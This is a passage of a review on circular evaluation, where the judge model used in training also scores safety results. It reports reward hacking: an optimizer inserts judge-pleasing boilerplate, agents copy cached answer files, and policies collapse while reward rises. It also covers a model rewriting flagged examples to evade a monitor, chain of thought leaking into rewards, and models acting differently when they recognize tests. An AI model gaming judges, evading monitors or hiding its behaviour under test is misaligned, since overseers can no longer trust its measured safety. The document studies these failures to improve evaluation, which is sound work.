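| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction barely improved on COMET, although it ranked systems somewhat more consistently across languages. Switching to MetricX or xCOMET worked no better than keeping COMET, even though one system's outputs had been chosen using COMET. A version of MINTADJUST with different inputs and training systems reached 0.8656 on all pairs. It was the best of 18 versions compared on the same data, so some of its lead is probably due to chance.

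### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence a policy without scoring any of its outputs, if the policy learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote. Developers often train a smaller *student* model on the answers of a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote those answers.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that these student models would not already have learned from another model's answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

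Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For judges i and j, the preference leakage score is:

Score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j)]

M(i) is the average win rate the two judges give i's student, and M(j) is the same for j's student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. M is then 50% for both students, and the score is 20%.

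For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%. The score measures how differently two judges treat the same students, so the near-zero scores could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased or that they preferred the same features and favored both students equally. In the second case, a developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers and evaluated with Llama could still get an inflated result.

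The researchers repeated the comparison between Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini with more distant relationships:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
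| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. A developer who checked only which model wrote the training data would miss this connection. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret, because those judges were also weaker, and noisier verdicts would bring both win rates closer to 50%.

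The score depended heavily on the training method. The 23.6% came from students that imitated the judge's answers. The score was 5.2% when students learned from the judge's choices between two existing answers. The second method is closer to what a training judge does, so the lower figure is somewhat reassuring. But those students learned from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the policy's new outputs thousands of times, which gives the policy many more chances to find what the judge rates highly.

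When asked whether a response came from their own student, judges did about as well as guessing, so recognition did not seem to be why they favored their students. The students' responses did differ, and a small classifier trained on them could tell which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting explained part of the preference. In a later test of GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, having another model rewrite the responses in a neutral style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing only the formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

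Preference leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and other questions without a single right answer. Many borderline decisions about harm are also matters of opinion, so safety judges may be more vulnerable to leakage than judges that check facts, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### A judge's preference for its own text and its family's

A judge shows *self-preference* when it favors text it wrote itself, whereas preference leakage concerns text by another model that learned from the judge or its relatives. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better. If they are worse, the bias can raise their scores to match those of other answers, which makes the judge look fair. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the judge's scores with separate reference scores for quality,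 and estimate its favoritism toward itself and toward its family separately.

Poor judgment can also look like favoritism. A judge that cannot solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it would approve any plausible wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

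The same problem affects measurements of family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four open model families to compare answers from the same four families, in both orders, with 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, 16 points more than it gave the other families on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, about the same as it gave the others. These figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi judge look neutral.

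That comparison mostly reflects the quality of the answers. The other judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support on average and Yi's 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges therefore each supported their own family's answers by 7.6 points more than the other judges did. By this measure, judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect did not shrink when human verdicts were added as a further control for quality, on the comparisons where two annotators agreed.

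Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is familiar. They assigned each token, or piece of a word, about twice the probability in their own family's text as in other text, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues claim only an association, not that familiarity causes the preference. Familiarity could also contribute to preference leakage, since a student that imitates a judge's answers will write text to which the judge assigns higher probability.

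The models in that experiment are old, and newer judges do not all favor their own provider. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. Relative to those votes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored systems from their own provider, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was biased against its own provider's systems. GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favored Anthropic's. Avoiding judges from a policy's own provider would not have removed GPT-6 Luna's bias toward Anthropic.

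### When judges from different providers agree

Han and Kim also tested how much a developer learns when a judge from another provider reaches the same conclusion. They used 4,000 comparisons among nine chatbots. For 23 pairs, users clearly preferred one chatbot over the other.

Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the users' favorite in 22 of the 23 pairs and got the same pair wrong, so using both added nothing. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs but was right on only seven. Only the human votes made it possible to identify Luna as the poor judge. Requiring Luna to agree with either of the other two judges left eight conclusions, seven of them right. The second judge thus filtered out most of Luna's errors, but it left 15 of the 23 pairs without an answer.

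In comparisons where all three judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of this overlap comes from noise in the votes, because one user with unusual taste can make every judge look wrong at once. The researchers therefore do not count it as proof of shared judge error. They did not study systems trained against a judge, and such training could make shared errors much more common.

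### Search engines and their judges

Search researchers encountered circularity early because judging whether a document is relevant is much like ranking documents by relevance. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considered how people and language models might share the work of judging, at a time when it was still unclear how well the models' judgments would match human ones. Umbrela, the judge described in the first section, later matched human rankings well enough for some researchers to suggest that it could replace human assessors.

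Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, replied that there is no fundamental difference between a language model that judges relevance and one that re-sorts search results. Umbrela's close agreement with people might only mean that it is a good ranking method. In one search competition, a team deliberately entered systems that used a language model's relevance judgments as their last ranking step. One entry that used such a judge scored 0.81 with Umbrela's labels but 0.63 with human labels.

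The overlap can also arise when no one intends to exploit the judge. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report that language-model judges are biased toward search systems that rank results with language models. They also note that Microsoft has retrained parts of its Bing search engine on labels from a language model.

In the re-sorting experiment by Dietz and colleagues, agreement between Umbrela's and people's rankings suffered most among the best systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After the re-sorting, tau was 0.63 for all 60 systems but only 0.44 for the top 20, where Umbrela and people disagreed on about 28% of pairs. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can inflate its scores even further,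 to near-perfect levels, if it has access to the judge's prompts or the facts on the judge's checklist.

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how using the same judge to build and evaluate systems could affect a whole field. Researchers first validate a judge against human judgments, using systems that do not contain such a judge. Developers then find that building the judge into their systems improves the results, and human assessors confirm the improvement. As more developers do this, the systems under evaluation become less like those used to validate the judge. Rankings increasingly depend on agreement with the judge, and developers may adopt worse systems because they score better.

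Dietz argues that using several judges, varying the prompts or choosing another model family would not permanently solve the problem, because developers can build each of these safeguards into their systems too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that different model families still learn from much of the same text. Dietz calls for new human labels in every round of evaluation, arguing that nobody can build human judgment into a system as a reusable component.

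Good evidence supports the early steps of the argument, including the real improvements and the loss of agreement with people, but the claim that worse systems will win across the field is a prediction. The argument is weaker for a single developer, who can keep a particular judge out of its own training even if the rest of the field uses it. Developers do build human judgment into their systems when they train reward models on people's preferences, but they can't build in how people will judge outputs that don't exist yet.

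### Improvements that held under other judges

Using the same judge twice does not always create a false improvement. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used Llama 3.3 to search for better prompts by comparing the answers that different prompts produced. They also used Llama 3.3 to score the final answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. To check for circularity, they took ten prompts from their method and ten from an earlier one, SPO, and gave the same saved answers to four judges from other families:

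| Judge | New method | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The new method won under every judge, and its advantage was slightly larger under two of the four outside judges than under Llama. All the judges scored the same answers, so differences between samples cannot explain the result.

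However, the conditions were favorable, because reference answers left the judges less room for error and searching for a prompt puts much less pressure on a judge than thousands of training steps do. SPO also uses a language-model judge to choose prompts, so any inflation common to both methods would cancel out in the difference between their scores. The table is good evidence that the new method is better than SPO, but it doesn't establish that either method deserves a score above 4.

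Changing the judge's family also helped in a competition to write reports from news articles. The evaluation measured how many key facts each report covered, using a checklist of questions and answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, had a language model write the checklists from source documents, then compared the resulting ranking of 59 systems with the ranking from human-written checklists. The two rankings agreed more closely when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the checklists (Kendall's tau of 0.73) than when Llama 3.3 did (0.32).

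Ten of the systems had used Llama to draw up their own lists of key facts before writing. These ten formed a separate cluster with highly inflated scores under the Llama checklists, but the cluster disappeared under the Claude checklists. The researchers credit both the change of model family and the use of source documents, but the Llama version also used source documents, so the documents alone were not enough to remove the cluster.

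Claude's advantage was smaller by a stricter standard, in which people wrote the checklists and also decided which facts each report covered. In the comparison above, an automatic judge made that decision for every checklist. The rankings from the Claude and Llama checklists both had a tau of 0.505 with the fully human ranking. Claude's checklists did clearly better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems (0.383 against 0.287). The researchers expect that the inflated cluster would return under Claude's checklists if the ten systems switched from Llama to Claude.

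## Case reports and disclosures from working systems

In translation and search, human ratings revealed when a system had scored higher because it was trained with the same judge that scored it. Companies that build AI systems rarely have such an outside check, so others learn that a judge was reused only if someone at the company notices the problem and publishes it.

### Self-improving agents in contract review

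*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) is one such account. Over several months, Wahi ran systems that improve AI agents by rewriting their instructions. One language model, the optimizer, proposes a change to an agent's prompt. The agent then works through a set of test cases, and the system keeps the change if the pass rate does not fall. Nine of the ten test sets covered contracts and other legal documents, and the tenth covered code quality. The agents' weights never change, and a run lasts about five rounds, far fewer than the hundreds of training steps in the experiments described earlier.

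Wahi lists eleven ways in which the evaluations failed. Three of them come with pairs of figures that look much alike, although the errors behind them differ:

| What happened | Higher figure | Lower figure | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimizer reworded explanations to suit the judge | 80.0% | 23.1% | Circularity |
| Agents could open files containing the answers | 100% | 68.1% | Leakage |
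| The team tuned a judge on a small subset | 80% | 51.9% | Overfitting of the judge |

Only the rewording is strictly a case of circularity, because the same judge supplied the scores that guided the rewriting and measured the result. The judge compared the agent's explanations of faults in contract clauses with a human reviewer's, and it gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by having the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

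Although the improvement was false, 80.0% may be closer to the truth than 23.1%. Wahi also reports that this kind of judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, the original pass rate was too low, and the fixed passage partly made up for an unfair penalty. The test sets with this kind of judge were also tiny, with at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% probably means 3 out of 13. A rate of 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases.

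The perfect score came from *leakage*, meaning that the answers to a test reach the system taking it. In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspace still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents found and copied these answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on one set of contract cases. Without the files or any tools, the same agent setup scored 68.1%. The judge correctly found that the copied answers matched the expected ones, so a second judge would also have given 100%.

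The same thing happened on six test sets, where the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Part of the difference may come from the loss of the agents' tools, which the clean runs removed along with the cached answers. Wahi discovered the copying through a faulty test case that required agents to report a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The agents with access to the files reported it, which no agent would do without copying the answer.

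In the third case, the inflated figure measured the judge, not the agent. The team adjusted a judge's prompt until its code-quality scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of a small subset of code directories. Across all 54 directories, the scores matched for only 51.9%. This is the statistical problem of reusing a test set, applied to the choice of a judge. Wahi gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. If it was the 15 that engineers had scored, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. But a model tuned to imitate the engineers had labeled those 39, so the change of labeler may explain some of the drop.

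Human labels did not always prevent such errors. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software could not read, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was slightly closer to people's scores than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. A person found the mistake by inspecting the prompt.

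Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from the largest test set, which had 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The second figure amounts to two cases, and repeating an unchanged evaluation often moved the result by one case. The same kind of judge graded both groups, so the comparison could show whether the optimizer had memorized particular cases but not whether it had learned what the judge rewards.

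### Two research communities that seldom cite each other

Some teams may reuse a judge because they have never read the research that warns against it. Gehrmann measured how separate research on evaluation metrics is from research on reward models. He collected up to 300 papers a year on each subject from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts, such as "metric" for evaluation metrics and "reward" or "policy" for reward models. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work in their own field.

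Gehrmann infers that the two fields repeat each other's mistakes and overlook each other's tools. His example is a benchmark in which reward models pick the better of two translations. Its creators had called for more sophisticated methods without testing any existing translation metric. CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, was right on 86% of the hard English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the example is stronger evidence for testing such metrics than for replacing the larger models.

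In a second experiment, language models judged whether a source article supported a summary, and did worse than a model trained for that task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models look for similar features, which is another reason for caution when judges from different companies agree.

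The keyword method is crude because a paper can discuss evaluation without using the word "metric". The study also measures citations rather than practice. Its findings make it plausible that many teams reuse judges unknowingly, but it doesn't count any that do.

### Anthropic's account of its own training

AI companies describe a new model and its test results in a *system card*, and some also publish risk reports about their models and safeguards. The most relevant passage is in the April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic stated that it does not directly train models against its alignment audits or the monitors that watch training and models in use. It also excluded public test sets from the training data and did not build close copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

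Anthropic does act on what the audits and monitors find. It says that when an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try remedies on that test. The training data for the remedy come from a source separate from both the audit and the test, and staff do not check the remedy against the original audit while developing it.

This arrangement puts much less pressure on the audit than using it as a reward would. Some pressure remains because the audit still determines which problems staff try to fix. After many rounds, the problems left in the model will tend to be ones the audit misses.

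The monitors were also less separate from training than the statement about training suggests. Anthropic used the same monitoring tools to watch reinforcement learning and to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. However, the translation experiments suggest that the effect of filtering may be small.

Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking. It detected about 90% of the examples often enough for them to be treated as a severe problem. It did not reliably detect one example in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

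Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably detected, so they would be harder to catch. After a single rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because the company does not train against the monitor. But the test also shows that a good monitor could quickly lose its value if a company did, since a training run gives a model far more than 50 attempts.

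### Accidental overlap

The same update disclosed a mistake involving the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Safety monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If the text also affects the reward, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good, which leaves the monitors with less evidence.

Because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which covered computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected their ability to keep secrets. The judges that supplied the rewards read the same text as the safety monitors but were separate from them,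 so this was not a case of one judge doing both jobs.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research lists earlier incidents with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding a smaller error in Opus 4.6. The criticism seems fair, since the larger error went unnoticed through the training of several models.

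Later disclosures also seem to undercut Anthropic's confidence that its evaluations were uncontaminated. Anthropic titled a section of its February 2026 risk report "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk", and in April it again called the risk low. For its August report, it had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these included repeated failures of a mechanism for excluding data from training and the leak of some evaluations into the training data. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

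The Claude model that reviewed the report acknowledged that it is closely related to the Claude models the report covers. If it is biased, it probably favors Anthropic, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the August report's view that such effects are minor. He argues that people who know what they will measure tend to shape their work around it, even if no test question enters the training data. Circularity could plausibly arise this way, but it would leave little evidence that anyone could count.

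Some of Anthropic's published results are hard to reconcile with heavily inflated safety scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior in an automated audit. If training had optimized heavily for these tests, the scores should have improved. The scores may still be inaccurate, because a judge can miss the same harms in all of these models.

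### What remains undisclosed

The April update's section on contamination does not identify the models that grade the alignment audits or state whether related models supplied rewards in training. Anthropic also redacted parts of that section. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how strongly the training judges' errors correlate with the audit judges' errors, and that correlation determines how much inflation an audit would reveal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences between the November system card's description of training and those in earlier cards, so the November description added little.

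Outside evaluators can use their own judges, but in the best-documented case the evaluator focused on a different question. METR (2026) assessed how much Mythos 5.2 could contribute to AI research, relying mainly on the model's performance on a programming task and on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A finding about research ability does not help establish whether a safety judge was independent of training. Mowshowitz separately discusses the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model.

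All of these disclosures concern a single company, so they don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do. A company that discloses more mistakes doesn't necessarily make more of them, because it may look harder for them or publish more.

### Awareness of being tested

A safety figure can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. This problem is separate from circularity, and switching to a new judge does not solve it.

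Suppose a model recognizes 800 of 1,000 test prompts as tests and answers those 800 harmlessly. It gives harmful answers to 5% of the other 200, the same rate as in ordinary use. Any perfect judge will find 10 harmful answers and report a rate of 1%, because the model's test answers don't represent how it behaves in use.

Developers need more realistic tests, or evidence from real use, to detect this. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's most concerning early behavior when employees used the model for complex work, rather than in its evaluations. That does not prove that the model recognized the evaluations, which may just have lacked comparable situations.

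Anthropic's August report treats test awareness as only partly undermining its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably more, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model would have the strongest reason to behave well during a test, so the assessment would be least reliable for the models that could do the most harm.

### Why nobody can give a rate

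Case reports come from people who noticed a problem. Teams that don't notice their judge inflating results have nothing to report, and teams that find no inflation have little reason to publish. Nobody knows how many teams of either kind there are. In about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi recorded 13 occasions when automatic checks rejected or reversed a change. Six were ordinary drops in the pass rate, and only a few involved attempts to get around the evaluation. Wahi warns against using the list of failures to judge how common each kind is, because the failures came up during other work, not in a systematic search.

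The size of the problem is just as uncertain, because the most dramatic figures are the easiest to notice and the most likely to appear in a paper. A false improvement of two points usually goes unnoticed, unlike an increase from 23.1% to 80.0%.

Safety evaluations can fail for reasons other than circularity, so a count of failures does not show how many circularity caused. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The earlier audits may have failed because they did not cover such situations, which can happen even when the judge is independent.

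A survey of published AI papers, modeled on the 2008 fMRI survey, could at least measure how common the practice is. Reviewers would record which judge supplied the rewards, filtered the data or chose the checkpoint, and which judge produced the reported result, and would mark papers that give too little detail to tell. To measure how much the practice inflates results, they would need the models' saved outputs and new human labels. For most commercial systems, only the developer has those outputs.

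## Ways to keep an evaluation judge independent

Outsiders rarely learn which judges were used to train a model, so the developer is responsible for keeping a judge out of training and for planning this before training starts. Developers can also keep things other than the judge out of training.

| Held out | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The winner's curse and memorized test questions | Every systematic mistake of the judge |
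| Criteria | Answers fitted to particular items in a rubric | The judge's general weaknesses, and anything both rubrics omit |
| Judge model | Mistakes that only the training judge makes | Mistakes that the two judges share |
| Model family | Some shared mistakes, such as a preference for the family's own style | Mistakes common to most language models |
| Evaluating organization | The developer's influence over what is tested and reported | Shared mistakes, if the outsiders use a similar judge |

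New prompts are the easiest to obtain, but they correct only for scores that were due to luck. New criteria help when a policy has learned to satisfy particular items on a checklist. Rubric Dropout does not provide new criteria, because the policy still trains on the whole rubric over time. An outside organization adds little protection against judge error if it grades with the same model that supplied the rewards.

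The simplest arrangement is to keep the evaluation judge out of training, as Yao and colleagues did in their image experiments. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-235B as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4 for several of their evaluations. Human annotators checked 100 of the judges' verdicts on individual criteria. Qwen had wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one, while Sonnet had wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. A strict evaluation judge is more likely to catch a policy that exploits a lenient training judge, but it will also understate how good the policy is.

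### An order of decisions

The 2009 policy for brain imaging starts with avoiding selection and ends with labeling a biased result. A safety evaluation can follow the same order:

1. Avoid selection where possible. If the team fixes the length of training in advance and releases the final checkpoint, no score influences that choice.
2. List every judge that influenced the policy through rewards, data filtering, or the choice of responses or checkpoints. Include any model whose answers or labels the training judge learned from. The developer has to show that the evaluation judge is independent of the models on this list.
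3. Before training, set aside a judge that is not on the list, along with a set of test prompts.
4. Save the released policy's outputs, score them once with that judge, and have people label a random sample.
5. If no independent judge is available, mark the figure as circular and do not base the main safety claim on it.

A team can also adapt the policy's test with random data by scoring one checkpoint on twenty separate sets of prompts, treating the results as if they came from twenty checkpoints, and running its usual selection and reporting steps. All twenty are the same model, so any reported improvement comes from the procedure. This test detects only circularity that arises from sampling noise. To check whether the procedure would detect judge error, the team could plant a known bias in the training judge.

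For a safety team, the scarce resource is a good judge with different weaknesses, not data.

### How a held-out judge is used up

A held-out judge stays independent only while nobody uses its scores to make decisions about the policy. Suppose a team completes ten training runs and keeps the one with the lowest harm rate according to this judge. The true harm rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and so does the judge's error. If both are normally distributed and independent, the chosen run will look about 2.2 points better than the average run, but only about 1.1 points of that will be real. The other 1.1 points come from the judge's error, so having the same judge score the run again on new prompts will not remove them.

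The choice was still worthwhile, because the team got a better policy. But the team has now used the judge for selection, so the published figure has to come from another judge. The same is true if the team stops a run because the held-out score has started to fall, or changes the reward after seeing that score. An outside evaluator's test also stops being independent if the developer keeps retraining until the policy passes.

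Human labels are used up too once a team has tuned a judge to match them, as Wahi's team found.

The reusable holdout suggests slowing this process by asking few questions, returning coarse answers and keeping a count. Suppose a separate group holds the test prompts and tells the developer only whether each policy passed or failed. Ten such answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so the developer's next policy can depend on the test prompts in at most 1,024 ways. A Bonferroni correction for that many candidates widens a 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to about 4.1. If the developer releases the first policy that passes, there are at most ten candidates, and 2.8 standard errors are enough. If the group instead returned exact scores on 1,000 prompts, each answer could take 1,001 values, and the same reasoning would require about 12 standard errors. The group needs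 a log of queries because the right correction depends on how many answers the developer received.

This guarantee covers sampling noise but not judge error. If the held-out judge has the same blind spot as the training judge, the first policy submitted may pass when it should fail, and the log will contain only one query. Coarse answers make a judge's mistakes harder to learn, but they don't protect against mistakes the policy already exploits.

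### Reward-model ensembles

A team can also combine several judges, in the hope that a policy cannot fool them all. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with five training judges in place of one. The five started from the same language model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average with a penalty for disagreement:

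Reward = average − λ × variance

If the five scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 1, so the policy gains nothing from fooling one judge.

With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules kept the gold score from falling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. With the plain average, the score fell when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single judge, preventing the decline took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

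In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary outputs, but their scores diverged on outputs optimized against one of them. Reward models built on the same language model gave inflated scores to one another's top-rated outputs. An ensemble built on different language models therefore worked better. In one summarization test, the outputs it selected beat the starting policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on a single language model and 85.3% for a lone reward model.

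Even the more diverse ensemble did not stop reward hacking. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's responses were. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members had learned to reward the same features, so a penalty for disagreement would not have helped.

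A larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the training judge detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. A held-out judge trained on the same labels as the training judge is therefore only partly independent of it.

Using judges from different model families did not prevent exploitation in a newer test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model learned to solve school math problems, with the average verdict of four judges as its reward. One judge was the model itself, and the others were Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, just as it had with one judge. Averaging was the weakest rule in the study by Coste and colleagues, so a more cautious rule might have done better. In a separate run with one judge, showing the judge the correct answer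 for 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

### Panels of evaluation judges

Shared errors also limit panels that only evaluate. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

Equivalent independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On a second dataset, the panel's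 majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. Kohli identified the best judge using the same data, which favors that judge, but luck would explain only one or two percentage points of its lead.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included a test on safety, in which judges decided which of two responses people had preferred. The table covers 300 pairs:

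| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

With 300 pairs, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in correlation between the small open models and the three leading models from different companies is too large to be chance. On a general benchmark, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07.

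In the Gaussian model described earlier, if a second judge's errors are as large as the training judge's, the fraction of the inflation it shows equals the correlation between their errors. By that rough guide, a second leading model would still show about 40% of the inflation, so changing the provider may help less than choosing a different kind of model. But the small models make more errors of their own, so a developer would need human labels to interpret their scores. The correlations among the leading models may also be overestimated. These models were right about 90% of the time on the general benchmark, so even a few wrong reference labels would account for much of what looks like shared error. The researchers checked for wrong labels using the open models, which make many more errors.

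A panel can also make a result look more certain than it is. In one comparison, ten judges each voted on the same 100 pairs. The result was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent (z = 2.03), but not when each pair was counted once (z = 1.52). Wrongly treating votes as independent changed the conclusion in up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues tried.

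### Testing for loopholes before training

A developer can look for a judge's weaknesses before a policy has had the chance to exploit them. The usual method is to show the judge known tricks and count how many it accepts. But a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined both rates into one number, which they call *exposure*:

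Exposure = responses per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

In the experiments, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 4% of responses and works 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step, while one that appears in only 0.3% of responses and works 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average.

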